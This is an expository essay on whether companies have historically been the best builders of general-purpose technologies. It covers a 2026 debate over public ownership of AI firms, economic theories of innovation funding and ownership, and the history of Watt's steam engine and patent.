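# Have companies been the best institutions for building general-purpose technologies? The historical record and the tests for alternatives

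## What the claim says and who makes it

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and a number of economists now include artificial intelligence (AI). Some opponents of public ownership of AI argue that companies should build it because they have the best record of turning broadly useful technologies into gains for society.

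The claim has three versions, which are easy to confuse. The modest version is that companies have often built general-purpose technologies and society has gained. A list of good cases is enough to support this, and few people on any side deny it. The stage version is that companies do one part of the work better than other institutions do, usually the part that brings a working technology to millions of users. Supporting this requires comparing companies with others who did the same part of the work under similar conditions, not just listing successes. The sweeping version is that companies beat every alternative at every stage. One clear case of a public laboratory or volunteer project doing better at some stage refutes this, though a defender can still argue that companies nearly always do better.

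The right policy depends on which version is true. If companies excel only at bringing technologies to users, a government could fund the research or do it itself, and leave the selling to companies. The record would justify leaving all of AI to companies only if something close to the sweeping version were true and AI resembled the earlier technologies in whatever made companies good at building them. Brookings, looking back over 150 years of the telephone, warns that policy goes wrong when people assume the future will behave like the past.

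### What counts as a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term "general-purpose technology" its usual meaning in a paper they circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. As Jovanovic and Rousseau summarize the paper's criteria, the technology should spread to most sectors (pervasiveness), get better over time and so keep lowering costs for its users (improvement), and make other inventions possible.

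Electricity meets all three. It reached factories, offices and homes, generation and transmission kept improving, and it made possible household appliances, television and eventually the electronic computer. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, does not qualify, because it does one job in one industry. Even so, the economic historian Alexander Field cites it as a single-purpose innovation with arguably large effects on total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and whose growth is the usual measure of technical progress. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, accept that other technologies can have some of the same effects. They define a general-purpose technology by its technical characteristics, such as how many other technologies depend on it and whether it has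 close substitutes, rather than by the size of its economic effect, so the label alone is not evidence that society gained.

A technology can also take decades to become general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, with no sharp date between. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the potential, but engineers could not make them efficient enough for wide use. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024), by a group of Google executives and economists, adds blockchain, nanotechnology and the internet of things (everyday objects with network connections) to the candidates that have so far proved too limited. Such cases make it hard to judge track records from the history, because a list of general-purpose technologies includes only the successes and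 leaves out investments in fuel cells, whether by companies or ministries.

Some scholars count only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution: steam, electrification and, more disputably, information technology. Bekar and colleagues prefer a broader class that includes the railway, the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship. Three cases are too few to support much generalisation about institutions, but a longer list adds technologies from economies very unlike today's.

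AI's place on the list is less contested. *AI and the Economy* (2026) and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) both count it as meeting all three criteria. Ben-Ishai and colleagues wrote more cautiously in early 2024 that AI appeared to have the potential to meet them, and that the economic benefits would not arrive automatically.

### Stages, payers and returns

An idea goes through three stages before it affects ordinary life. Invention produces the first working version, development makes it reliable and affordable, and deployment spreads it to users. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* dates a similar sequence of breakthrough, first usable product and mass standard. For the personal computer, the dates are 1971 (the microprocessor), 1977 (the Apple II and its rivals) and 1981 (the IBM PC). For AI, they are 2012 (the image-recognition network AlexNet), 2019 (OpenAI's language model GPT-2)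 and 2022 (ChatGPT).

Dates like these depend on what counts as the beginning of a technology, and that choice affects who gets credit for it. Computing could be dated from the microprocessor, which a company invented, or from the electronic machines of the Second World War, which governments paid for.

The funder of a piece of work pays for it and the performer does it, and the two are often different. Suppose a government grant pays a university laboratory to demonstrate a new kind of transistor. A company licenses the design and spends six years and its own money reducing the defect rate. The air force buys the first chips at a price no private customer would pay. Government purchases like this are called procurement. The company then sells the chips to phone makers around the world.

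People can agree on every fact about the chip and still disagree about who built it, because they emphasize different stages of the work. Those who look at invention will credit the state as funder and the university as performer. Those who look at development will credit the company and perhaps, to a lesser extent, the air force. Deployment is almost entirely the work of companies. The economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that the state took the early risks behind many such products, emphasizes invention, while admirers of the company emphasize deployment.

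The word "gains" needs the same care, because the private return on an investment goes to the investor, while the social return is the gain to everyone, including the investor. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a better industrial motor and earns $120 million from it, while customers and imitators gain a further $80 million that they never pay for. The private return is 20 percent and the social return is 100 percent. The $80 million is a spillover, a benefit or cost that falls on people who neither made nor paid for an innovation. Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep, in this case 60 percent ($120 million out of $200 million). If the motor instead caused $50 million of damage to a river and outsiders gained nothing, the company would still earn its 20 percent, but society would have spent $100 million to get $70 million. Profit is therefore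 weak evidence of social gain, since it can understate or overstate it, and an argument from the social record of companies has to count spillovers as well.

It also has to account for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if a different institution had done the work, or if nobody had. If a rival would have brought out the same motor three years later, the company deserves credit for only those three years of benefits. The same applies to public projects, since a grant may pay for something a company was about to do anyway. Because nobody can rerun history, researchers look for natural experiments, which are historical events that changed one condition for some groups but not others, so that the difference between the groups gives an estimate of the effect.

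### The kinds of institution

Institutions that have built or run broadly useful technologies differ in who controls them and where any surplus goes, so framing the choice as "companies or the state" leaves out most of the possibilities.

| Kind of institution | Who controls it | Where a surplus goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned company | Shareholders, through a board | To shareholders, or back into the business | Apple |
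| Regulated monopoly | Shareholders, within prices and duties that a regulator sets | To shareholders, up to a limit | The old American telephone system |
| State agency | Officials who answer to a government | To the public budget | NASA |
| University | Trustees and academics, sometimes with a government | Into research and teaching | University of Toronto |
| Nonprofit | A board with a stated mission | Into the mission | Wikimedia Foundation |
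| Cooperative | Its members, who may be customers, workers or producers | To members, or back into the service | A rural electricity cooperative |
| Commons | The community that develops and shares it | Usually there is none to divide | Linux |

The regulated monopoly is the least familiar of these today. Brookings uses the telephone to explain how it arose. Duplicating wires and switches made little sense, so each area tended toward a single network, which economists call a natural monopoly. In exchange for its monopoly, the company running the network took on duties such as connecting with other networks and giving access without discrimination. Shareholders still owned the company, but it did not face the competition that people usually have in mind when they praise private enterprise.

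A commons is a resource or body of knowledge that a community develops and shares under its own rules, without one owner who can exclude others. In AI, the developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. The developer of a fully open model also publishes the training data and code. A company can release either kind without giving users a say in how it trains the next model.

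Many real cases mix public and private roles. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, give the examples of Volkswagen and Renault, which are partly owned by public bodies, and the chipmaker Intel, which became a hybrid. The Biden administration had awarded Intel a grant, and in 2025 the Trump administration demanded a 10 percent stake in the company as it retired that grant. The American public went from funder to part-owner, while Intel kept making the chips. Classifying such a firm as "private" or "public" leaves out the most important information, which is who paid, who did the work and who held the shares at each stage.

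### The dispute of 2026 over who should own AI companies

Public ownership of AI companies became a political issue in the United States in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. His main reason is that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, from books and songs to computer code, which the companies mostly took without permission or payment. He argues that the public should therefore share the wealth, as Alaskans share their state's oil revenue. He also wants the public to have votes and board seats so that it can block decisions that hurt people.

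Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on June 18 under which a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, would hold the stock. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate those businesses, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in the country a little over $1,000. The threshold is $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026).

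Others on Sanders's side of the question want something different. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for more than a half stake. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both of his aims, democratic control and a public share of the proceeds, but prefers another remedy. Wilkins and Tucker defend public stakes on democratic grounds, because they would give people some say over how a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They fault the Trump administration for taking its stakes with almost no public discussion.

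Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts Sanders's compulsory tax with the voluntary stakes President Trump had in mind, which would give the government a direct cut of AI companies' success and make Americans partners in it. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government a 5 percent stake. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called those talks very preliminary and added that OpenAI hoped other AI laboratories would give similar stakes. An unnamed source in The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* said Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration.

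Companies would still build AI under Sanders's bill, the stakes under discussion and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of widely owned AI companies. These plans would change who holds the shares, who votes and who collects the dividends. The record of companies against state agencies is therefore only indirect evidence about such plans. A closer test would compare the performance of companies with large public shareholders to that of companies without them.

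Full nationalisation also has advocates. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few untrustworthy owners should not control it. He points to AI researchers who keep building systems they think might kill everyone. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett had argued in May for nationalising only parts of the industry, as states have done with nuclear weapons and central banks. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, lists their reasons as the danger of misuse, the political power that a handful of firms could acquire, and the decades of publicly funded research behind today's models.

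Khanna's reply is a version of the claim about companies. He writes that governments are rarely the fastest or most creative builders of cutting-edge technology, because bureaucracies favour caution and accountability over trial and error. He thinks state-owned laboratories might produce safer AI, but that it would very likely be slower and less capable. He grants that the case for state control is strongest for the most powerful models, and thinks state control makes least sense for the thousands of firms that build applications on them.

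Adam Thierer makes the fullest historical argument against public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 8, 2026). He sees markets as a discovery process in which many firms try things and most fail, and he credits the internet's success to the freedom to experiment in this way. He argues that state control replaces this process with political choice, and that officials come to protect the firms they oversee while firms learn to please officials. His examples are American communications and broadcasting, where licences, price controls and limits on entry protected monopolies while markets stagnated, and airline regulation. The economist Alfred Kahn found the airline regulator so captive to the airlines that he helped abolish it.

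By the table's categories, most of those cases are regulated monopolies or private firms under licence, and few are state agencies that built a technology themselves. Thierer groups them all with public ownership. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. Apart from efficiency, he objects that a government with a stake in AI companies could pressure them to shape the answers people get from their models. He prefers broad-based taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

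Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also argue from history that light-touch technology policy has served America well. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) concludes from the Soviet Union's record, despite early triumphs such as Sputnik, that breakthroughs come from decentralised exploration. He wants policy to protect competition rather than particular firms. On that view, private ownership is not enough, because an AI industry that shrank to one or two dominant companies would carry some of the same risk of stagnation as one run by a government ministry.

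## What economic theory predicts about companies, states and shared projects

Economists have tended to give different answers to the questions of who should pay for a new technology and who should build it. In the best-known work on funding, they conclude that companies left to themselves spend too little on research, but in the best-known work on ownership they find that companies usually have stronger reasons than state agencies to improve a product and to make it cheaply. Both conclusions can be right, so the case for public funding does not by itself justify a public laboratory.

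### The case for companies

Friedrich Hayek's case for markets starts from how little anyone knows. Nobody can say in advance which engine or computer design will prove useful, and the knowledge that would help, such as a mechanic's sense of which part wears out first, is scattered among millions of people. Prices let people use some of that knowledge without anyone having to collect it. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, and wire makers use less of it without needing to know why. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek (1968) describes competition as a way to find facts that people would otherwise never learn or use. If ten firms try ten designs and customers buy only two of them, everybody learns which designs sell, which a planning office could not have looked up beforehand.

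Competition therefore matters only where its outcome is unpredictable, as Beck points out in *Competition As A Discovery Procedure*, a summary of Hayek's lecture. Hayek accepted that nobody can test the theory directly in the cases where it is most interesting, because nobody knows what the right outcome would have been. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) uses the same premise to criticize Hayek. If the consequences of innovation are unpredictable, they may be bad as well as good, so a fast pace of discovery does not prove that markets serve the common good.

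*The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959), a survey of the research up to then, stresses that inventors respond strongly to the profits they expect, even though they often work under great uncertainty. Losses are useful too, because a company that keeps making something nobody wants runs out of money, and its engineers and buildings go to someone else. A ministry can keep a failing project going for as long as it can get a budget. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called the expectation of such rescue a "soft budget constraint". Private firms can have one as well, if they are so large that a government would not let them fail.

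Companies can also raise large sums for risky work, because each shareholder can own a little of many firms and so survive the failure of any one. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, accepts this but argues that spreading the risk weakens the incentive to succeed, because managers who own few of the shares do not get the full reward for good decisions. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small research projects. Arrow thought this was the best that private enterprise could do, but still an imperfect solution.

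Joseph Schumpeter defended large corporations more strongly. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he argued that the competition that matters comes from new products and methods, which destroy old businesses, and that big firms with some shelter from rivals are often best able to develop them. This is hard to reconcile with Hayek's argument, which depends on many independent attempts. Arrow gave a reason to side with the smaller challengers. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 a year and a much cheaper production process would raise that to 90. The process is worth only 30 a year to the monopolist, who already has the 60. An outside inventor who could license it to a competitive industry could collect the whole 90. If developing the process costs the equivalent of 50 a year, only the outsider would profit from doing so.

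Arrow proved that the same ordering holds for small cost reductions. But he assumed that the inventor can enforce the licence, and he granted that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the benefits of an invention. He also classed a firm with a temporary lead, which newcomers can still challenge, as closer to competition than to monopoly. So anyone defending companies has to say which market structure they mean.

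### Why companies may spend too little on knowledge

Richard Nelson also made the classic argument that profit alone will attract less money to basic research than society should want, because the research benefits many people who never pay for it (*The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, 1959). Arrow extended the argument to invention in general and gave three reasons for underinvestment. First, research is risky, and full insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. Second, inventors can keep only part of the value they create. Third, letting one more person use existing knowledge costs almost nothing, so any price high enough to reward the inventor also excludes some people who could have used it.

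His example is a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. To collect the discovery's full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance, everyone who tests related metals because of the finding, and everyone who benefits from those tests. No patent law could keep track of all these benefits. Selling the information privately is also hard, because buyers cannot judge its worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. The problem is worst for basic research, whose main use is as an input to other people's research.

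Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, has to finance part of research and invention, but not that government should carry it out. He doubted that the firm had to be the basic unit for organizing research, since individual talent seemed to matter more. He suggested research institutes funded by industry, government or charity, as well as contracts with individuals. He also acknowledged that a public funder would struggle to decide how much to spend and how to get value for it.

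Terence Kealey's book *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996) argues that science would do better without government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes his reading in history as wide but selective. In economic theory, private firms can also do too much research. Two firms racing for one patent, for example, may each spend heavily on it, although society needs only one of them to succeed. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) takes several theoretical objections to public research support seriously but still finds, on the evidence, that markets alone would devote too few resources to new knowledge.

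Nelson later came to see the argument as one-sided. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he objects to treating universities as a remedy for "market failure", because market failings do not explain what universities do well. He still believed, as he had argued in 1959, that universities and public laboratories were better places than companies for basic research because their researchers publish openly. But he no longer believed that basic researchers work without practical problems in mind. Much of the science that industry uses comes from fields such as computer science and materials science, where practical use is part of the purpose.

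### The extra problem with general-purpose technologies

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 paper extends the argument from science to technology development. In their model, one industry makes a general-purpose technology and several others use it, but each user industry has to invent its own applications. This structure creates two kinds of spillover.

The vertical externality runs between the maker and each user industry. A better chip makes it more worthwhile to design a medical scanner around it, and a better scanner makes it more worthwhile to improve the chip. Each side gets only part of the gain from its own effort, so each does less than would be best for the two together. The horizontal externality runs among the users. When scanner makers invent a new use for chips, they enlarge the market, which gives the chip maker more reason to improve the chip. Car makers and banks then get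 a better chip without having paid to develop the scanner. The scanner makers ignore that benefit when they decide what to spend. Because every industry reasons this way, innovation is, in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's phrase, "too little and too late".

For example, an improvement might cost 100 to develop and be worth 30 to each of ten industries, or 300 in all. If its maker could capture a quarter of that value, or 75, it would lose 25, so it wouldn't build the improvement and society would miss out on a net gain of 200. A quarter is generous, since the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep a far smaller share. There are at least four ways to get the improvement built, and each has a drawback.

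**Monopoly.** A patent, or control over something users need, lets the maker charge more. Suppose an improvement costs 100 to develop, and the higher price drives away the users who value it least, reducing its total value from 300 to 240. If the maker captures half of that value, it earns 120 and makes a profit of 20, so it goes ahead. Society's gain after the development cost is 140, instead of the 200 it would have been if those users had stayed.

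The loss can be larger if users respond by inventing less themselves. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect a few firms to dominate the supply of the models underlying generative AI, more through complementary assets than through patents or secrecy. Complementary assets are the things a competitor needs besides the invention itself, such as computing power and non-public data. That concentration could weaken the incentive to develop applications in the rest of the economy. Patents on research tools can also stop rivals outright. Nelson describes a Johns Hopkins oncologist who patented an antibody that picks out stem cells, and one company licensed the patent exclusively. Another company was first to develop a workable way to isolate the cells, but a court ruled that it had infringed the patent, which was very broad, and the company in effect closed down.

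**Subsidy.** A grant of 30 would leave the maker with a profit of 5 at the original price, and no user would go without. If raising taxes costs the economy an extra 0.3 for each unit raised, the grant causes a loss of 9, and society still gains 191. That is much better than monopoly, but the calculation assumes that officials know the gap is 25. The maker knows its costs better than they do, and it has a strong incentive to claim that it needs 60, or to ask for a grant towards something it was going to build anyway.

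**Procurement.** An advance order for 30 fills the same gap, and the government gets a product for its money. American military purchases of early chips are a standard example. The drawback is that the buyer's needs shape the product. Much also depends on the form of the contract. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch contrasts two ways of buying aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money and flew them against each other at Dayton, Ohio. The winner got a production contract, while the others lost the money they had spent. By the time Hitch was writing, a new aircraft or missile could cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion to develop, and companies competed with drawings and estimates. They had reason to make those estimates optimistic, and the Air Force tended to choose companies that did. The winner then developed the product at the government's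 expense, with no remaining competitor.

Arrow was less critical of contracts that repay a company's costs. They let a government choose the firm that is best at the work rather than the one that can best afford a loss, and a firm that performs badly may not get the next contract.

**A shared project.** If each of the ten industries contributes 10, the improvement gets built, nobody has to pay to use it, and each industry gains 20. But any one of them would gain 30 if it paid nothing and the others went ahead. Four industries could still fund the project by paying 25 each, for a gain of 5 apiece, but three would have to pay more than 33 each for something worth 30 to them. The project therefore depends on whether at least four will commit themselves while knowing that the others may contribute nothing.

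Under three of these remedies, a company would normally still do the work. Ruttan (2008), in *General Purpose Technology, Revolutionary Technology, and Technological Maturity*, reads this literature as showing that public investment is necessary, and doubts that private investors are patient enough to produce new general-purpose technologies on their own. In the later model he cites, by Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey, either a planner who directs the research or a private sector that the government subsidises out of taxes can reach the efficient result. Neither officials nor companies deceive anyone in such a model, so choosing between them requires other theories.

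### When private owners cut the wrong costs

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. The choice would not matter if a contract could describe everything the government wanted. But a contract for running a prison can specify the number of beds and can hardly specify the good judgement of the guards. Whoever owns the prison decides everything the contract leaves out.

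In their model, a manager can put effort into cutting costs, which also lowers quality somewhat, or into improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without the government's agreement but needs it to get paid for better quality, and the owner and the government split that gain equally. A public manager needs the government's agreement for both kinds of change. The public manager's reward also depends on λ, the fraction of an idea's value that the government would lose if it replaced the manager.

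| | Reward for cutting costs | Reward for improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Society | Saving minus damage to quality | Whole benefit |
| Private owner | Whole saving | Half the benefit |
| Public manager | λ/2 × (saving minus damage to quality) | λ/2 × benefit |

Suppose that finding a way to run a prison with less-trained guards takes effort worth 1, saves 10 and does 9.5 of damage to safety, so society loses 0.5. The private owner gains 9 and makes the change. The public manager would get at most half of the 0.5 that remains after subtracting the damage from the savings, which is less than the effort, and so doesn't make the change. Now suppose a better education programme for prisoners takes effort worth 4 and brings a benefit of 10. The private owner gets 5 and goes ahead. A public manager with a λ of 0.5 would get only 2.5 and does not. With a λ of 1, the public manager would also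 get 5 and go ahead, so public ownership would be better only because it avoids the change to less-trained guards.

So private provision in the model is always cheaper, but its quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues leave out cases in which the damage from a cost cut exceeds the savings, and including them would strengthen the case for public provision. Competition strengthens the case for private provision, because if customers can judge quality and switch suppliers, a company that makes its product worse has to accept a lower price and no longer has an incentive to cut too far.

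In *State versus Private Ownership*, Shleifer concludes that state ownership is likely to be better only when four conditions all hold: cost cuts can seriously harm quality in ways no contract covers, innovation matters little, competition is weak, and suppliers have little need for a good reputation. Even then, he would often prefer a nonprofit. His example of a job for government employees is running the American president's aircraft. A general-purpose technology fails the innovation condition almost by definition, since it keeps improving, though a mature service built on one, such as a local power network, might meet it. Shleifer also sees a case for public control when a government expects to change its mind often, as in wartime, and does not want to pay a contractor for each change.

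This theory also leaves out the underinvestment that worried Arrow. In the model, the government is the customer and knows what a better prison is worth to society, and no benefits go to outsiders who don't pay. The theory therefore applies to who should run a project that someone has already agreed to pay for.

### What politics does to each arrangement

Public-choice theory, which economists such as James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed, treats politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. Workers at a state firm know what they would lose if it closed, while each taxpayer hardly notices the cost of keeping it open. Shleifer cites Britain's coal mines, which governments paid to keep open for three decades after the Second World War because the miners' union could bring a government down. He also cites a Turkish state coal company whose yearly losses per worker were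 six times the national income per head. He considers ending such spending the main benefit of privatisation around the world.

Private contracts also give politicians opportunities for corruption. Hart and colleagues show how a corrupt politician could prefer privatisation even where it is inefficient. The buyer of a prison gains lasting bargaining power with the government and will pay a bribe for it, whereas a warden whom the state can dismiss has little to offer. Patronage gives politicians the opposite incentive, to keep jobs on the public payroll. The same reasoning applies to subsidies and procurement, since companies lobby for grants and orders just as unions lobby for jobs. Arrow reports that Hitch also thought governments centralised research too much and avoided risky inventions. These objections apply to nearly every public remedy for underinvestment, and most strongly to those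 that give officials the most discretion.

### When a commons can work

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) showed that users can manage a shared resource themselves without ruining it, contrary to economists who thought that only private owners or the state could protect it. She studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that users had run, some of them for centuries. The lasting ones had clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules that suited local conditions, and a say for most users in changing those rules. Users or people accountable to them watched for cheating, punished repeat offences more heavily than first ones, which drew light penalties, and settled disputes cheaply. Outside authorities let users organise, and large systems nested small groups inside bigger ones.

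People can't use up knowledge as they can a fishery, so a commons in software or science has less trouble with overuse than with getting people to contribute. In "Coase's Penguin" (2002), an essay on free software and similar projects, Yochai Benkler argued that volunteers can produce something large if they can split the work into independent modules, if many of the modules are small enough for someone with a little spare time, and if combining the pieces and weeding out bad ones takes little effort. Contributors then need only modest motives, such as wanting the result for themselves or enjoying the work.

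In the example of the ten industries, these conditions matter more than the total cost. If a thousand people can each supply a piece worth 0.1, a commons might produce the improvement without a contract. If the 100 has to go into a single factory before anyone benefits, volunteers cannot build it in their spare time, and the project needs a sponsor or binding contributions.

### Predictions by stage

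The theories disagree most about invention and development, where historical evidence can help to separate them.

| Theory | Invention | Development | Deployment | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery through competition | Many independent attempts beat one plan | Rival designs improve faster than an official one | Firms find uses that nobody planned | Single public programmes often find better designs than rival firms |
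| Large firms with market power | Corporate laboratories lead | Big firms carry long, costly projects | Fast, but at prices above cost | Newcomers or public laboratories make most major advances |
| Knowledge that others can use freely | Companies spend too little, above all on basic research | A smaller gap, because patents and secrecy help | Patents and secrecy limit use | Companies fund plenty of basic research without public support |
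| Spillovers between makers and users | Too little, too late | Slow without early buyers or coordination | User industries adapt late | Makers and users invest early with no outside help |
| Contracts that leave out quality | Private owners try harder | Private owners work faster and more cheaply | Cheaper, but worse where customers cannot judge or switch | Public providers match private costs and innovation |
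| Public choice | Officials avoid risky ideas | Failing state projects survive | Jobs and prices follow votes | Governments close failures as readily as companies do |
| Commons | Works if contributors want the result | Works if the task divides into small pieces | Free use speeds adoption | Shared projects fail even when the work divides easily |

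## Steam, electricity and mass production: technologies that companies led

Steam power, electricity and mass production are the strongest historical case for companies. Private inventors and investors took each most of the way from a first working version to wide use, at a time when governments paid for very little industrial research. Governments still helped in every case. Some of that help, such as courts and ordinary patent law, was open to people in any trade. It weakens the case for companies only slightly, since no institution builds much without a working legal system. Help aimed at one technology, such as a special Act of Parliament for one engine or a government order that pays for a new way of making guns, weakens the case to the extent that the technology would otherwise have come later or not at all.

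### Newcomen, Watt and Boulton

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, built the first commercially successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Newcomen and his partners sold the engine under an older patent belonging to Thomas Savery, and customers had installed about a hundred engines by the time the patent expired in 1733. Bottomley (2016) estimates in *The British patent system during the Industrial Revolution, 1700-1852* that Newcomen earned about £10,000 from the engine.

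Every stroke of a Newcomen steam engine cooled the cylinder, and reheating it wasted coal. James Watt, an instrument maker who was repairing a model of the engine for the University of Glasgow, realised in the mid-1760s that he could condense the steam in a separate vessel and keep the cylinder hot. He patented the separate condenser in 1769, but his first customers' engines did not start work until 1776.

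Private backers paid for the years in between, and the money nearly ran out. According to O'Sullivan's *Power & Profit* (2021), Watt ran up such debts that he gave up two-thirds of the patent to a financial partner. The partner then ran into trouble too, and in 1772 his share went to Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer of buttons and other metal goods, in payment of a debt. Boulton had married two sisters from a rich family in succession and sunk much of their fortune in a business that was losing money, so he badly needed the engine to make a profit. The engine also needed accurately bored iron, so Watt went to John Wilkinson, a cannon borer who had the only machine in England that could do the job, according to Ruttan's *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006).

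Engineers judged an engine by its "duty", the pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel of coal. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) gives duties of 7 to 10 million for improved Newcomen engines, 18 million for Watt's early pumping engines and 26 million for his later ones. Customers paid for the construction, while Boulton and Watt supplied drawings, supervision and a few critical parts. The firm made its profit from an annual charge equal to one-third of the customer's fuel savings compared with a Newcomen engine. Because the charge depended on how much fuel the engine actually saved, it addressed Arrow's problem that buyers cannot judge an invention until they have it.

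The firm's share of the value depended on which engine it chose for comparison. According to *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844), the standard was an old engine with a duty of about 7.04 million, which lacked the engineer John Smeaton's improvements. If that engine burned 100 bushels a day, a Watt engine with a duty of 18 million would do the same work on 39, so the mine would save 61 bushels and pay the firm the value of about 20. But an engine that Smeaton built in 1772, with a duty of 9.45 million, would have burned only about 74. Measured against Smeaton's engine, the saving would be 35 bushels, and the same payment would be well over half of it. Mine owners later complained about the standard, and O'Sullivan concludes from the firm's archive that its calculations substantially overstated the engine's benefits. Even so, Cornwall's copper and tin mines, which had to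 bring in their coal by sea, installed 49 of the pumping engines between 1777 and 1801.

Public policy had helped to create this market. In 1741 the government agreed to refund the duty on coal for engines that drained Cornish mines, and by 1775 the county had about 60 Newcomen engines that Watt could replace. The refund only removed a tax that the government had imposed. Parliament helped Watt much more in 1775, when it extended his patent to 1800.

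### Did Watt's patent hold steam back?

Without the extension, the patent would have expired in 1783. In *James Watt*, an excerpt from their 2008 book against patents and copyright, the economists Boldrin and Levine argue that the extension let Boulton and Watt suppress better engines and slowed economic growth. They calculate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year during the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it. Fuel efficiency changed little before 1800 but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. Jonathan Hornblower patented a two-cylinder engine in 1781 that they consider much better than Watt's, but it used a separate condenser, and Boulton and Watt eventually beat him in court. Other engineers, including Richard Trevithick, held back their improvements until Watt's patent expired. Watt himself had to use a less efficient gear until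 1794 because James Pickard had patented the use of a crank to turn a wheel.

The horsepower comparison is much weaker than it looks. Boldrin and Levine explain in a note that they start from 5,000 horsepower in 1760, nine years before the patent, and reach 35,000 in 1800. Their 1815 figure of 100,000 is the average of the estimates for 1800 and 1830, which implies about 165,000 in 1830. On these numbers, steam power grew by about 5 percent a year before 1800 and slightly more than 5 percent a year afterwards. More horsepower was added each year after 1800 mainly because the total was already larger. Bottomley, who draws on the same survey of engines, also finds no change in the growth of installations during the patent. Boulton and Watt were responsible for less than a quarter of the engines built in that period.

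The rise in efficiency came too late to fit the argument well. According to Nuvolari, Cornish mine owners stopped paying the charge after 1800 and neglected their engines for a decade. Improvement began after 1811, when mine managers started to publish each engine's performance so that engineers could learn from the best engines.

The economists George Selgin and John Turner have answered Boldrin and Levine at least three times. *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist* (2006) rejected an earlier claim that the patent delayed the Industrial Revolution by up to two decades. *Watt, Again?* found many of the same faults in the 2008 version. *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011) deals with high-pressure steam, which later engines relied on. Selgin and Turner argue that high-pressure engines were delayed partly because many people believed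 they were too dangerous. The patent may even have sped up their development, because Trevithick revived a supposedly obsolete technology to invent around it. The two sides also disagree about what the patent covered. Organizations and Markets' *Intellectual Steam* (2010) summarises Selgin and Turner's view that the law of the time did not allow a patent on a general idea, only on a specific device such as the condenser. Nuvolari thinks the patent was broad enough to cover any engine that used steam to push the piston.

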